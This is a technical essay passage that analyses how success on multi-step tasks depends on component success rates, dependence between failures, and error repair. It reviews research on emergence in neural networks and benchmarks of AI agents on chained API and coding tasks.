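A later test with mathematics comes closer to the product model. *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions* (2024) describes questions written to require two randomly paired skills. Models' success rates on these questions were close to the square of their success rates on MATH, an existing set of problems, so a model with 50% on MATH would get about 25% on the new questions. Squaring the average is valid even if some skills are weaker than others, because the average product of two independent random draws is the product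 of their averages. The comparison assumes that a typical MATH problem needs only one skill of similar difficulty. Because the new questions combine only two skills (n = 2), the results also provide little evidence about sharp rises.

### When a single skill arrives suddenly

In the product model, success on the whole task rises suddenly even though each component improves gradually. In some experiments, the components themselves improve suddenly, so success on the whole task can jump even without compounding.

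Researchers often study skill learning with a task called sparse parity. The network receives a string of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones in a few hidden positions is odd or even. In the multitask version, extra "control" bits specify which of several sets of positions to use. Each set counts as one skill. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) made some skills much rarer than others in the training data. They found that a small network learned each skill along an S-shaped curve, with the most common skills first.

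They explain the shape with a model in which the strength of a skill is the product of two parameters, one per layer. As one parameter grows, the other grows faster, so learning starts slowly and then speeds up. If R is the strength on a scale from 0 to 1 and R₀ its starting value, then

R = 1 / (1 + (1/R₀ − 1) × e^(−vt))

where v is proportional to how often the skill appears in training. After fitting one constant on a network with a single skill, Nam and colleagues could predict when a network would learn each of five skills.

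A skill that starts at R₀ = 0.001 reaches 10% of full strength at 4.7/v and 90% at 9.1/v, a ratio of only 1.9. In the random-learning-time model, a task needs about 60 skills before its rise is that sharp on a logarithmic time axis. A steep curve is therefore poor evidence of many components. (The real networks took somewhat longer to complete each skill than the formula predicts, because several neurons contribute to a skill and learn at different speeds.)

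Tasks that combine skills also take longer to learn when some of those skills are rare. Nam and colleagues found that the time it takes to learn the kth most common skill grows as a power of k, with an exponent of 1.6 in one of their settings. With that exponent, a task that needs the hundred most common skills takes about 40 times as long to learn as one that needs only the ten most common. The logarithmic delay in Okawa and colleagues' toy model holds only if all skills take about the same time to learn.

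Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, trained a network on 64 parity tasks of differing frequency. The loss on each task dropped abruptly, but the drops came at different times. The transition in the weighted average was 22.6 times as broad as that of the median task, so a smooth average loss can hide abrupt drops on individual tasks.

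They also built 32 tasks, each combining its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. The answer was 0 if both parities were 1, and 1 otherwise. The loss on one of these tasks fell in two steps, first when the network learned the task's own parity and again when it learned the shared one.

Scoring by accuracy would hide the first step. Before learning either parity, the network can do no better than always answer 1, which is right 75% of the time. After learning only the task's own parity, it can determine the answer half of the time and is at chance otherwise, so its accuracy is still 75%, even though the remaining uncertainty about the answer has fallen from 0.81 bits to 0.5. Accuracy then jumps to 100% when the network learns the second parity.

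### When skills join up

Alternatively, a model may have all the separate skills but not yet be able to combine them. Nayak and Varshney (2024), in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus*, suppose that training on texts that use two skills together creates a link between them. They also suppose that a model that can combine A with B and B with C can combine A with C. Under these assumptions, a model can do a task if chains of links connect all the skills the task needs.

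If links form at random, the skills stay in small separate clusters until each has an average of one link. Beyond that point, a single large group forms. The share g of all skills that belong to it satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−bg)

where b is the average number of links per skill. A task with m skills is certainly possible if all m belong to the large group, so accuracy is at least g^m. The table gives the values for m = 5.

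| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the large group | Lower bound on accuracy, five skills |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 0.02% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

The bound g^m looks like the product model, but its suddenness comes from g, which is zero up to the threshold and then immediately starts to rise. Raising g to the fifth power makes that start more gradual, so here too the number of factors doesn't cause the suddenness.

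Nayak and Varshney add several levels of skills, with each level requiring skills from the one below. Performance on a task that draws on a single level jumps abruptly as models grow. It rises more smoothly if the task draws on many neighbouring levels, and it rises, levels off and rises again if the task draws on widely separated levels. Nayak and Varshney chose the parameters that produce these curves rather than measuring links in a real model.

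*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) applies similar mathematics to transformers trained on an artificial language. The networks suddenly acquired general rules of the language, and their performance on several narrower tasks improved at around the same time. The theory models links between two sets of items and predicts that the threshold grows with the square root of the product of their sizes. If one set were four times as large, the model should therefore take about twice as long to start following the rule.

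### Learning the parts is not always enough

In the random-learning-time model, a network can perform a composite task as soon as it has learned all the component skills. Experiments since 2025 suggest that networks often have to learn how to combine the skills as well.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on four parity skills of four bits each and a composite task, the parity of all 16 bits. The networks learned the separate skills first. Within 2 billion training examples, 27 of 40 networks also learned the composite task, compared with none of 40 trained on the composite task alone. Training on the separate skills clearly made the composite task easier to learn, but 13 networks still failed to learn it. Michaud and colleagues caution that the task is contrived and that effects on real tasks may be weaker.

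*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same order of learning in a smaller example. A network began to learn a four-bit parity just after it had reached perfect accuracy on the two-bit parities that make it up. In both experiments, the combined skill becomes much easier to learn once the model has learned its parts, so its learning time depends on theirs.

In other settings, models do not always learn skills in this order. Minniti and colleagues made a network learn composite parities before their parts by showing it the composites more often. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) finds that transformers learning arithmetic often acquire its subskills in parallel or in reverse, for example getting the higher-place digits right before the lower ones.

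In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of order in language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. During training, they tracked 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks, such as doing both. Composite tasks mostly emerged after their parts, and tasks emerged in a similar order across models (average rank correlation of 0.81).

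This doesn't show that the models learned the composites from their parts. Liu and colleagues count a task as emerged when accuracy passes a fixed threshold, such as 80%. In the product model, two parts with 85% accuracy each give a composite accuracy of 72%, so the composite passes the threshold later than its parts even if the model has nothing more to learn. The agreement between models also disappeared when Liu and colleagues measured emergence relative to each model's best score.

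Several papers report that success on separate skills doesn't settle success on their combination:

- *Partial success.* *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) describes small Qwen models trained separately to use stored knowledge and to use information in the prompt. The ability to combine the two emerged only "to some extent" as both improved, and more so in the larger model.
- *Practice in combining.* *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) concludes that models must also meet skills inside combinations before they can recombine them in new and longer ones. When the researchers left one way of routing results between steps out of the training combinations, performance fell. Putting it back largely restored performance, and short combinations helped more than long ones.
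- *New decisions.* *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A composite task can offer several usable skills at once, and single-skill training never requires the model to choose between them. Even perfect accuracy on single skills therefore doesn't rule out failure on the composite task.

The product model can accommodate this with one more component, the ability to combine the skills. If that component succeeds with probability q, then P = q × p^n, and a jump in q makes P jump even when n is small. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) suggests that gradual improvement, lasting failure and sudden success could all come from the same learning process, depending on how the training facts are organised. If the facts don't determine a relation the task needs, more training on them should not help,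 but adding one fact that links them may make the inference possible.

### Telling the explanations apart

All of these mechanisms can produce a flat line followed by a rise, so we can't identify the cause from the composite curve alone. Measuring the components at the same points in training would narrow down the possibilities.

| Explanation | Components, tested separately, as the whole task starts to succeed | Effect of requiring more components |
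|---|---|---|
| Gradual components multiply | All improve smoothly, and their product matches whole-task success | The rise comes later, by an amount the component curves predict |
| One skill arrives suddenly | One component jumps at the same time as the whole task | None, if the model already has the added skills |
| Skills join up | They already succeed, and many combinations begin to work together | The first successes come at about the same point, but high accuracy comes later |

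One could test the product model on tasks like those of Liu and colleagues by multiplying the accuracies of the simple tasks at each checkpoint and comparing the result with accuracy on the composite task. If composite accuracy stayed well below the product and then caught up, that would suggest that the model learns to combine the skills in a separate step. If it followed the product throughout, that would support the product model. Each training run has to be examined separately, because averaging runs that jump at different times produces a smooth curve.

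## What changes when the components succeed or fail together?

Multiplying the components' success rates gives the whole-task success rate only if the components are independent. Otherwise, the whole-task rate can be higher or lower than the product, even when the model already combines the parts perfectly. We can see how large the gap can be by holding each component's success rate fixed and varying only which failures happen in the same attempt.

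Two components that each succeed in 90% of attempts will succeed together in 81% of attempts if they are independent, 90% if they always fail in the same attempts, and 80% if they never fail in the same attempt. Testing each component separately would give a 90% success rate in all three cases.

The average number of failures per attempt is also the same in all three cases, at 0.2, because averages add up whether or not the components are independent. With n components that each have error e, the average is ne, and

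1 − P = ne / m

where m is the average number of failures in those attempts that have at least one. An attempt with ten failures is no worse than an attempt with one, since neither solves the task. Whole-task success is therefore higher when failures bunch together in a few attempts (large m) than when they spread out over many.

### The highest and lowest possible success rates

Without any assumption about dependence, we can say that

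max(0, 1 − (e1 + e2 + … + en)) ≤ P ≤ min(p1, p2, …, pn)

These are the Fréchet bounds, an idea that goes back to George Boole. P can't exceed the upper bound because the task can't succeed more often than its weakest component. P equals the lower bound when no two components fail in the same attempt.

P reaches the upper bound if each attempt has a single quality level and each component succeeds whenever that level is above the component's threshold. When the component with the highest threshold succeeds, so do all the others. Adding components then doesn't lower P, as long as none is harder than the hardest one already in the task. For example, a task with a thousand equally reliable components would be no harder than a task with one such component.

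| Components n | Component success p | Lowest possible P | Product | Highest possible P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 20 | 94.9% | 0% | 35% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% | 90.5% | 99.9% |

The range can be very wide. In the third row, where each of 100 components succeeds 99% of the time, P can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

When failures are rare, dependence can also raise P much more than it can lower it. In the last row, it could lower P by at most half a percentage point but raise it by more than nine. The product is about exp(−ne), which is close to the lower bound of 1 − ne when ne is small. Independent failures this rare seldom occur in the same attempt, so spreading them out further lowers P only slightly.

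### When is the product a lower limit?

For two components, P equals p1 × p2 plus the covariance of their successes. If the components succeed together more often than they would if they were independent, the covariance is positive and P is greater than p1 × p2.

With three or more components, the whole task can succeed less often than the product of the component success rates, even if every pair is positively correlated. Suppose that in 60% of attempts exactly one of three components fails, chosen at random, and that in the other 40% all three fail. Each component succeeds 40% of the time. Any two succeed together 20% of the time, which is more than the 16% expected under independence. But all three never succeed together, although the product of their success rates is 6.4%.

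A stronger condition, which Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) call association, does guarantee that P is at least the product. Their paper, *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, was a report from Boeing's research laboratories. Components are associated if the covariance is zero or more for every pair of scores for an attempt in which neither score ever goes down when a component changes from failure to success.

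The proof for whole-task success takes one line per component. Let one score be 1 if the first component succeeds, and let the other be 1 if all the remaining components succeed. Since their covariance isn't negative,

P(all succeed) ≥ p1 × P(components 2 to n all succeed)

Applying the same step to components 2 to n, then 3 to n, and so on, gives P ≥ p1 × p2 × … × pn. In the three-component example, the argument fails at the first step because the second and third components succeed together 20% of the time, but never when the first also succeeds.

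Association can be shown without checking every possible pair of scores. Esary and colleagues prove that independent quantities are associated, and that nondecreasing functions of associated quantities are associated too. The components of a task are therefore associated if their successes depend on a set of independent factors and no factor helps one component while hurting another. Some factors, such as the clarity of the instructions or the quality of the plan, may affect many components, and others only one. The Boeing report covers quantities that take finitely many values, and the journal paper that followed, *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967), also covers continuous ones.

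### Attempts that are good or bad throughout

A simple way to model positive dependence is to let the component success rate, Q, vary between attempts. For example, the model might get nearly every component right after a correct reading of the problem, but make more errors on all of them after a misreading. If components are independent once Q is fixed, then P is the average of Q^n over attempts.

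The beta distribution is a convenient choice for Q because it covers the range from 0 to 1 and makes the average easy to calculate. It has two parameters, which we can write as sp and se, where p is the average success rate, e = 1 − p, and s is their sum. Any two components then have a correlation of 1/(s + 1), so a smaller s means stronger dependence. Whole-task success is

P = (1 − e) × (1 − se/(s + 1)) × (1 − se/(s + 2)) × … × (1 − se/(s + n − 1))

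Suppose p is 0.949 and s is 10, which gives a correlation of 0.09. About a third of attempts then have a component success rate above 99%, and about 4% have one below 80%. The table compares this case with independent components. These figures, like the others for this model, are calculated rather than measured on AI systems.

| Components n | P if independent | P with correlation 0.09 | Effective number of components |
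|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 69% | 7 |
| 20 | 35% | 56% | 11 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 28% | 24 |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 9% | 46 |

A correlation of 0.09 would be easy to overlook in data on two components. With 100 components, it raises success more than fiftyfold.

The last column gives the number of independent components that would produce the same success rate, or ln P / ln p. How this effective number grows depends on the factors in the formula for P. The factor for component i + 1 is its chance of success when the i components before it have all succeeded. Its error in that case is e × s/(s + i), which shrinks as i grows because a run of successes is evidence that the attempt is a good one, not because later components are easier. With s = 10, ten successes in a row halve the expected error on the next component.

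When e is small, ln P is close to minus the sum of these errors and ln p is close to −e, so the effective number of components is approximately

1 + s/(s + 1) + s/(s + 2) + … + s/(s + n − 1)

Since the terms shrink roughly as s/i, the sum grows only as s × ln n once n is much larger than s.

| Actual components n | Effective number, correlation 0.01 | Correlation 0.09 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
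| 10 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 69 | 24 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 239 | 47 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 913 | 116 | 14 |

The same amount of dependence has more effect on longer tasks. A correlation of 0.01 between components hardly matters for a task with ten components, but it effectively removes three-quarters of the components from a task with a thousand.

### The effect on the curve against scale

If components are independent and follow the scaling law, n components need n^(1/k) times the scale that one needs, where k is how fast component loss falls with scale. If s stays fixed as models improve, the effective number of components replaces n, at least while errors are small. With a correlation of 0.09, the 100-digit answer in the earlier example would need about 590 times the model size that a single digit needs to reach 50% success, instead of 10,000 times.

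The shape of the curve barely changes. The table gives the figures for 100 components with k = 1.

| Dependence between components | Scale at which P = 50% (one component = 1) | Increase in scale from P = 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 100 | 21.9-fold |
| Correlation 0.09 (s = 10) | 24 | 22.5-fold |
| Correlation 0.5 (s = 1) | 5 | 26-fold |
| Always fail together | 1 | 21.9-fold |

This kind of dependence removes most of the delay in the rise but leaves its width roughly unchanged. Adding components also delays the rise much less. Going from 100 components to 10,000 would require 100 times the scale if the components were independent, but only about 3 times with s = 10.

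Task success still rises more sharply with component success as n grows, but it sharpens far more slowly than when components are independent. The width of the rise is about 2.2 divided by the effective number of components. For 100 components with s = 10, the width is 0.09, compared with 0.022 under independence.

These results assume that s stays fixed, but there is no general reason why it should. If failures cluster more as models get bigger, the effective number of components falls along with the component errors, and both changes raise the success rate. Suppose a tenfold increase in scale cuts the error on each of 100 components from 5% to 0.5%. With independence at both scales, success would rise from 0.6% to 61%. If the effective number also fell from 100 to 5, success would rise from 0.6% to about 98%. Bigger models could equally lose their shared causes of failure first, which would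 leave the remaining errors closer to independent and make the rise more gradual. A curve that is unusually steep on the log(−log P) plot could therefore come from a change in dependence, even if every component follows the scaling law exactly.

### The same correlation with different success rates

The beta distribution is only one form of dependence, and the correlation between pairs of components isn't enough to determine P. The table compares four ways 100 components could fail. In all four, each component succeeds 98.01% of the time, and in the last three, any two components have a correlation of 0.49.

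| How failures occur | Average failures in a failed attempt | Whole-task success P |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 2.3 | 13% |
| 99% of attempts have one random failure, and in 1% everything fails | 2.0 | 0% |
| In about 1% of attempts everything fails, and otherwise each component fails 1% of the time, independently | 3.1 | 36% |
| Each attempt draws its own success rate from a beta distribution | 20 | 90% |

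The third row could describe an agent whose connection drops at the start of about one attempt in a hundred. The dropped connections account for half of each component's failures and nearly all of the correlation, but they ruin few attempts. The other half of the failures are independent, so the effective number of components is about 51. In the last row, even the failures outside the worst attempts tend to occur in the same attempts, and the effective number is about 5.

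The component success rates and the pairwise correlation alone do not determine whether such a task succeeds 0% or 90% of the time. Measuring the mean number of failed components per failed attempt, m, would be more useful, because 1 − P = ne/m holds for any form of dependence.

### Components that compete for a budget

Components can also interfere with each other. Suppose an agent has ten subtasks of equal length but only enough time for nine, so it drops one at random. Each subtask succeeds 90% of the time, and multiplying these rates gives 35%, but the agent never completes the whole task.

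A milder case works the same way. Let the agent have time to do eight of the ten subtasks carefully, which always succeeds, while it rushes the other two, which succeed half the time. If it chooses the two at random, each subtask again succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that both rushed subtasks succeed is 25%, so P is 25% and not 35%. (If it always rushed the same two, P would still be 25%, but testing each subtask would show eight at 100% and two at 50%, and the product would be correct.)

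Joag-Dev and Proschan, in *Negative Association of Random Variables*, describe the general condition under which P is at most the product. It holds, for example, when a fixed number of items fall at random into several boxes, or when someone draws items from a limited stock without putting them back. Both are reasonable models of a fixed budget, because an item that goes to one component is no longer available to another.

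Competition differs from a budget that is spread more thinly as the task grows, as in *Skill-Mix*, because a thinner budget lowers every component's success rate. A budget can have both effects at once, and separating them requires measuring component success within the full task instead of testing each component alone.

Negative dependence can make the rise in P more sudden. At the lower Fréchet bound, P is exactly zero until the expected number of failures, ne, falls to one, and then rises as 1 − ne. This is a real threshold, since even a very large test would find no successes below it. P goes from 10% to 90% as ne falls from 0.9 to 0.1, which takes a ninefold increase in scale when k = 1, compared with 21.9-fold for many independent components. Here too, n cancels out, so adding components moves the threshold to a larger scale but leaves the ninefold width unchanged.

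### Does positive correlation make success fall faster?

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, claim that positively correlated errors make success fall faster with task length than the product predicts. They tested how reliably AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, and an appendix gives a mathematical argument for the faster decline. It assumes that each of n steps fails with probability e and that the failures of any two steps have a covariance of ρe², where ρ is positive. Khanal and colleagues show, correctly, that the variance of the number of failed steps then grows with the square of n. From this they conclude that

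P ≤ exp(−ne − ρe² × n(n − 1)/2)

The conclusion doesn't follow. A higher variance around the same average can mean more attempts with many failures and also more attempts with none. Two steps are enough to check it. Their exact success rate is

P = (1 − e)² + ρe²

so positive covariance raises P, while the claimed limit, exp(−2e − ρe²), goes down. With e = 0.1 and ρ = 5, the true success rate is 86%. Independence gives 81%, and the formula says that P can't exceed 78%. For three or more steps, P can fall below the product even when every pair is positively correlated, as in the examples above, but this takes a special arrangement of failures that covariances alone can't establish.

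Restating the claim in their discussion, Khanal and colleagues say that the probability of failure grows at least in proportion to e × exp(ρn). This can't hold for long tasks, because the expression grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1.

The intuition behind the claim is that "a confused agent tends to stay confused". This is history dependence, meaning that a later step's success rate changes with what happened earlier in the same attempt. Suppose the first of two steps fails 10% of the time, and the second fails 10% of the time after a success but 50% of the time after a failure. Both steps succeed in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attempts, the same as if the agent never got confused, because under all-or-nothing scoring an attempt that fails the first step is already lost. But the extra errors lower the second step's average success rate from 90% to 86%, so the product of the measured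 rates is 77%, below the true 81%. Lasting confusion reduces whole-task success only if the agent could otherwise have repaired its first error.

The measurements are also inconclusive. Khanal and colleagues tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks, grouped into four sets by how long they take people. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat long tasks as four times as long as short ones, so independence predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, on long tasks, and the model solved 22.2%. They report a similar shortfall for Mistral Nemo on medium tasks. But on long tasks, eight of the ten models scored above the prediction from the same calculation, including Mistral Nemo (12% against a predicted 8%) and DeepSeek V3 (85% against 74%).

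The factor of four is also doubtful. The short tasks take people up to 5 minutes and the long ones 30 to 120 minutes, but the number of steps an agent needs doesn't follow human time closely. Khanal and colleagues note that document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Each group also contains different tasks, so the components may be harder in one group than in another.

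Attempts that end before the agent completes the first subtask have also been cited as evidence of correlated errors. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such attempts rises from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest. Errors in earlier subtasks can't explain this rise, because no subtask comes before the first. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a long task is harder.

Their introduction gives a clearer example of positive dependence. On τ-bench, a test for agents that deal with customers, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved retail tasks 61% of the time and succeeded in all eight of eight tries 25% of the time. If the tries had been independent, with the same success rate on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 1.9% of the time. Some tasks were probably much easier for the model than others, so its successes were concentrated on those tasks.

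Khanal and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate. But if a task's components tend to succeed or fail together, making them independent without changing their success rates would lower whole-task success or leave it unchanged. The advice makes more sense for repeated tries at one step. In the million-step puzzle, voting worked only because different votes rarely contained the same error.

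### When the agent can repair errors

So far, the whole task has failed if any component failed. But an agent that edits a program or a document can often go back and correct a mistake, and then success depends only on the final state.

Suppose that the work is either correct or faulty. At each step, an error enters correct work with probability e, and the agent repairs faulty work with probability r. If the work is correct at the start, the chance that it is correct after n steps is

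P = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) × (1 − r − e)^n

If r + e is less than 1, the last term shrinks towards zero and P levels off at r/(r + e), where errors appear and disappear equally often. The table uses an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps n | No repair | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 57% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 50% | 91% |

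Repair makes little difference over ten steps, but over 1,000 steps success depends almost entirely on the ratio of r to e and no longer on the number of steps.

Adding steps to a task that is already long therefore doesn't delay the rise in success. If only the error rate improves with scale, P goes from 10% to 90% as e falls from 9r to r/9. With k = 1, this takes an 81-fold increase in scale, compared with a 21.9-fold increase in the product model. If repair improves by the same factor as the error rate, it takes only a ninefold increase. Models that get better at both doing and checking their work could therefore show a fairly sharp rise that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

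The number of separate parts in the finished work still matters. If a document has 100 sections that develop errors and get repaired independently, with e = 1% and r = 10% for each, then each section has a 91% chance of being correct at the end. The chance that all 100 are correct is therefore only about 0.007%. The product model applies here to sections instead of steps, with r/(r + e) as the component success rate.

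Repair can also make the results of successive checks depend on each other. Esary and colleagues prove that if a machine breaks down and is repaired at constant rates, its states at different times are associated. The chance that it works at all of several inspections is therefore at least the product of the separate chances. The same holds for the step-by-step version when r + e is at most 1. With e = 1% and r = 10%, long-running work passes a single check 91% of the time. It passes two checks five steps apart 87% of the time, compared with 83% if the checks were independent.

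Some errors, such as a payment to the wrong account, can't be repaired. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a model with three states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In their example, at each step, clean work has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. Without repair, the work has about a 5% chance of being clean after 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance of repairing contaminated work at each step, this rises to about 60%.

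In this model, the chance of clean work keeps falling towards zero instead of levelling off, because the agent can't recover work that has failed for good. At each step, contaminated work has a 5% chance of failing for good and a 25% chance of being cleaned up, so about one contamination in six ends in permanent failure. The effective error rate is therefore about a sixth of 3%, or 0.5% per step. The chance of clean work now halves about every 150 steps instead of every 23, and by the same formula it is below 1% after 1,000 steps.

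These rates are illustrative, and Wang and colleagues' data can't supply real ones. They examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together, mostly on questions that required web searches or calculations. They traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In 72% of the runs, evidence that contradicted the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs. The agents sometimes responded, usually by retrying or changing the plan, but no response fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the underlying mistaken belief.

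Wang and colleagues' results don't establish that r is close to zero, because the study covered only failed runs. In each run, they followed an error that had, by definition, survived to cause the failure. The sample therefore excluded runs in which the agents corrected every error and succeeded. Even in the failed runs, the agents made some repairs. People had previously marked a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of these it came before the error that Wang and colleagues identified. In most of those 11 cases, the agents had corrected the marked mistake, and a different error caused the failure. The records also come from Anthropic's language model Claude, and no human annotators have checked how consistent its judgments are.

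Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agents would have restarted with the same fault. This kind of repair would have a high r for some errors and an r of zero for others, and the errors it can't fix would still accumulate with every step.

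Wang and colleagues also quote figures for the coding agent SWE-agent using GPT-4, drawn from both successful and failed work. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall, but 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The lower rate after a failure could mean that the failure itself made the next edit less reliable, or only that edits that fail at first tend to be harder.

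## Do AI agents on multi-step tasks succeed as often as independent steps would predict?

Measured success rates are higher than independent steps would predict in some tests and lower in others. In one set of tests, agents completed chains of 20 subtasks almost twice as often as predicted. In another, models that had to solve five competition problems in a row sometimes got them all right less than half as often as predicted.

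To make the comparison, researchers first measure how often an agent completes each stage of a task when they hand it correct results for all the earlier stages. A stage is a component large enough to check separately, such as one bug fix. They multiply these rates and compare the product with the share of full runs in which the agent completes every stage without such help. Peng and colleagues express the result as a number that they call the horizon residual:

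horizon residual = ln(predicted success / observed success)

For the four repairs in their earlier example, the predicted success rate was 41%. If the agent completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41. The effective number of components is then about 10, meaning the agent completes four repairs about as often as it was predicted to complete ten. A residual of zero means the prediction was right, and a negative residual means the agent did better than predicted.

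### What can move the residual away from zero

Let q_i be the success rate on stage i when the agent starts from correct earlier results, and let r_i be its success rate on the same stage in full runs where it has completed all the earlier stages itself. Observed success is then exactly

P = r_1 × r_2 × … × r_n

This holds for any form of dependence, because each factor is already conditional on the earlier successes. The horizon residual is therefore the sum of ln(q_i/r_i) over the stages. In the four-repair example, Peng and colleagues suppose that the stages contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The agent would then complete the four repairs 65%, 49%, 44% and 72% of the time in the full run, compared with 80% for each in separate tests. The third repair's rate drops the most, but the cause could be an earlier problem, such as a careless edit during the first repair.

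Several things can make r_i differ from q_i, or make the product the wrong prediction in the first place.

| Cause | Effect on the residual | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared competence: some runs go well throughout | Lowers it | Full runs tend to have either no failures or several |
| Lower success late in a run | Raises it | The agent does worse on the same stage when it keeps its accumulated history |
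| Repair of earlier errors | Lowers it | Early errors have disappeared by the end of the run |
| Components that the task never required | Lowers it | The agent still passes when it skips a stage |

These effects can cancel each other out, so a residual near zero doesn't prove that the components are independent. Peng and colleagues also warn that longer tasks may contain harder stages. The separate tests therefore have to use the same stages as the full run.

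Estimating the residual precisely takes many trials when success is rare. By the paper's approximate formula, the 95% interval around the example's 1.41 would run from about 0.8 to 2.0 with 100 trials of each repair and 100 full runs. With 20 of each, it would run from almost zero to 2.8.

### Twenty API subtasks in a row

Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found in *APIFlow-Bench* that agents completed chains of subtasks much more often than the product of their success rates on the separate subtasks would predict. They tested 19 models on tasks that use APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data or actions from another. A typical task begins with a failed request, such as one with an expired login token, and the agent has to finish the job. They generated 13 simulated environments, or "worlds", each with a storyline of up to 20 subtasks. Every model attempted the subtasks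 separately and in chains of increasing length, with five tries at each task.

For chains of two subtasks, predicted and observed success were both about 84%. For chains of 20, multiplying the subtask success rates predicted 41.4% success, but the models succeeded 74.4% of the time, a residual of −0.59. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed single subtasks 94.9% of the time on average, so it would complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains if the subtasks were independent, but it completed 72.7%.

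One likely reason is that many subtasks didn't have to succeed. The grader checked the final answer, the final state of the simulated system, and only those earlier results that later work depended on. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept such dependencies sparse and gave the agent a single compressed goal rather than a list of 20 jobs. Half of the successful runs on 20-subtask chains used 14 or fewer tool calls, so those agents can't have made a separate call for each subtask. If only about seven subtasks had to succeed, the product model would give roughly the observed 74%, even with no correlation between subtasks.

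Wan and colleagues suggest that shared competence also contributes, since a model that handles a world's early subtasks tends to handle its later ones. Results from repeated tries at the same tasks partly support this. For the strongest models, the share of tasks passed on all five tries was only 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points below the average pass rate. If tries were independent and every task had an 88% pass rate, a model would pass all five tries on only 53% of tasks. Success therefore depends mostly on the task and much less on luck in a given run. But these results don't show how strongly the subtasks within a run depend on each other.

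The 74.4% average covers nine worlds, and in two of them the models passed only 4% and 18% of their runs. Based on the published failure counts, the pass rate in the other seven was about 92%, almost the same as the 92.9% for single subtasks. In the two difficult worlds, agents nearly always put the system into the right final state but then reported a wrong value or left out a required field. Most of the drop therefore came from a few chains whose final output the models couldn't get right, rather than from a steady loss with each added subtask.

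The sample is also small. Only eleven worlds had all 20 subtasks, and Wan and colleagues left two of them out of the comparison because no model passed their longest chains. There is a case for leaving them out, because the graders for those chains check intermediate steps that the instruction doesn't mention, but doing so raises the pooled observed rate from 60.9% to 74.4%. GPT-5.5's 72.7% includes both worlds, unlike the pooled 74.4%. Without them, it would be 88.9%.

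Wan and colleagues work for Postman, which sells software for building and testing APIs and so has a commercial interest in benchmarks of API skills. They published the tasks and more than 44,000 transcripts, so outsiders can check the grading. A stricter test could use the same worlds and require every subtask's result at the end of the chain.

### Coding agents that inherit their own edits

When coding agents build on their own earlier work, their success on later parts falls sharply. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 chains of real bugs from 54 Python projects. The bugs in each chain, nearly always three, affect overlapping code, and the projects' developers fixed them one after another. Seven models attempted the bugs under two main conditions. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when the researchers installed the developers' fixes for all earlier bugs before each new one,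 and 36.5% when the agents worked on the code as their own earlier edits had left it.

If bugs were independent, the average success per bug would stay the same however many bugs a chain contained. The average fell, so success on individual bugs must have changed, which compounding can't explain. This average doesn't measure success on whole chains. To see how that changed, we can average the published results over all models and set-ups.

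| State of the code before each bug | First bug fixed | Second bug fixed | Third bug fixed | Product of the three | All bugs in the chain fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' fixes installed | 55% | 63% | 65% | 23% | 20% |
| Agent's own earlier edits | 56% | 35% | 22% | 4% | 17% |

Success on the third bug falls from 65% to 22%, but the share of chains with every bug fixed falls only from 20% to 17%. In the top row, attempts at different bugs can't affect each other, so the 20% is an estimate of what the product model predicts. (It differs from the 23% because it combines the bugs within each chain, while the 23% multiplies averages over all chains.) The horizon residual is therefore ln(20/17), or about 0.16, which is small and hard to distinguish from zero with only 100 chains.

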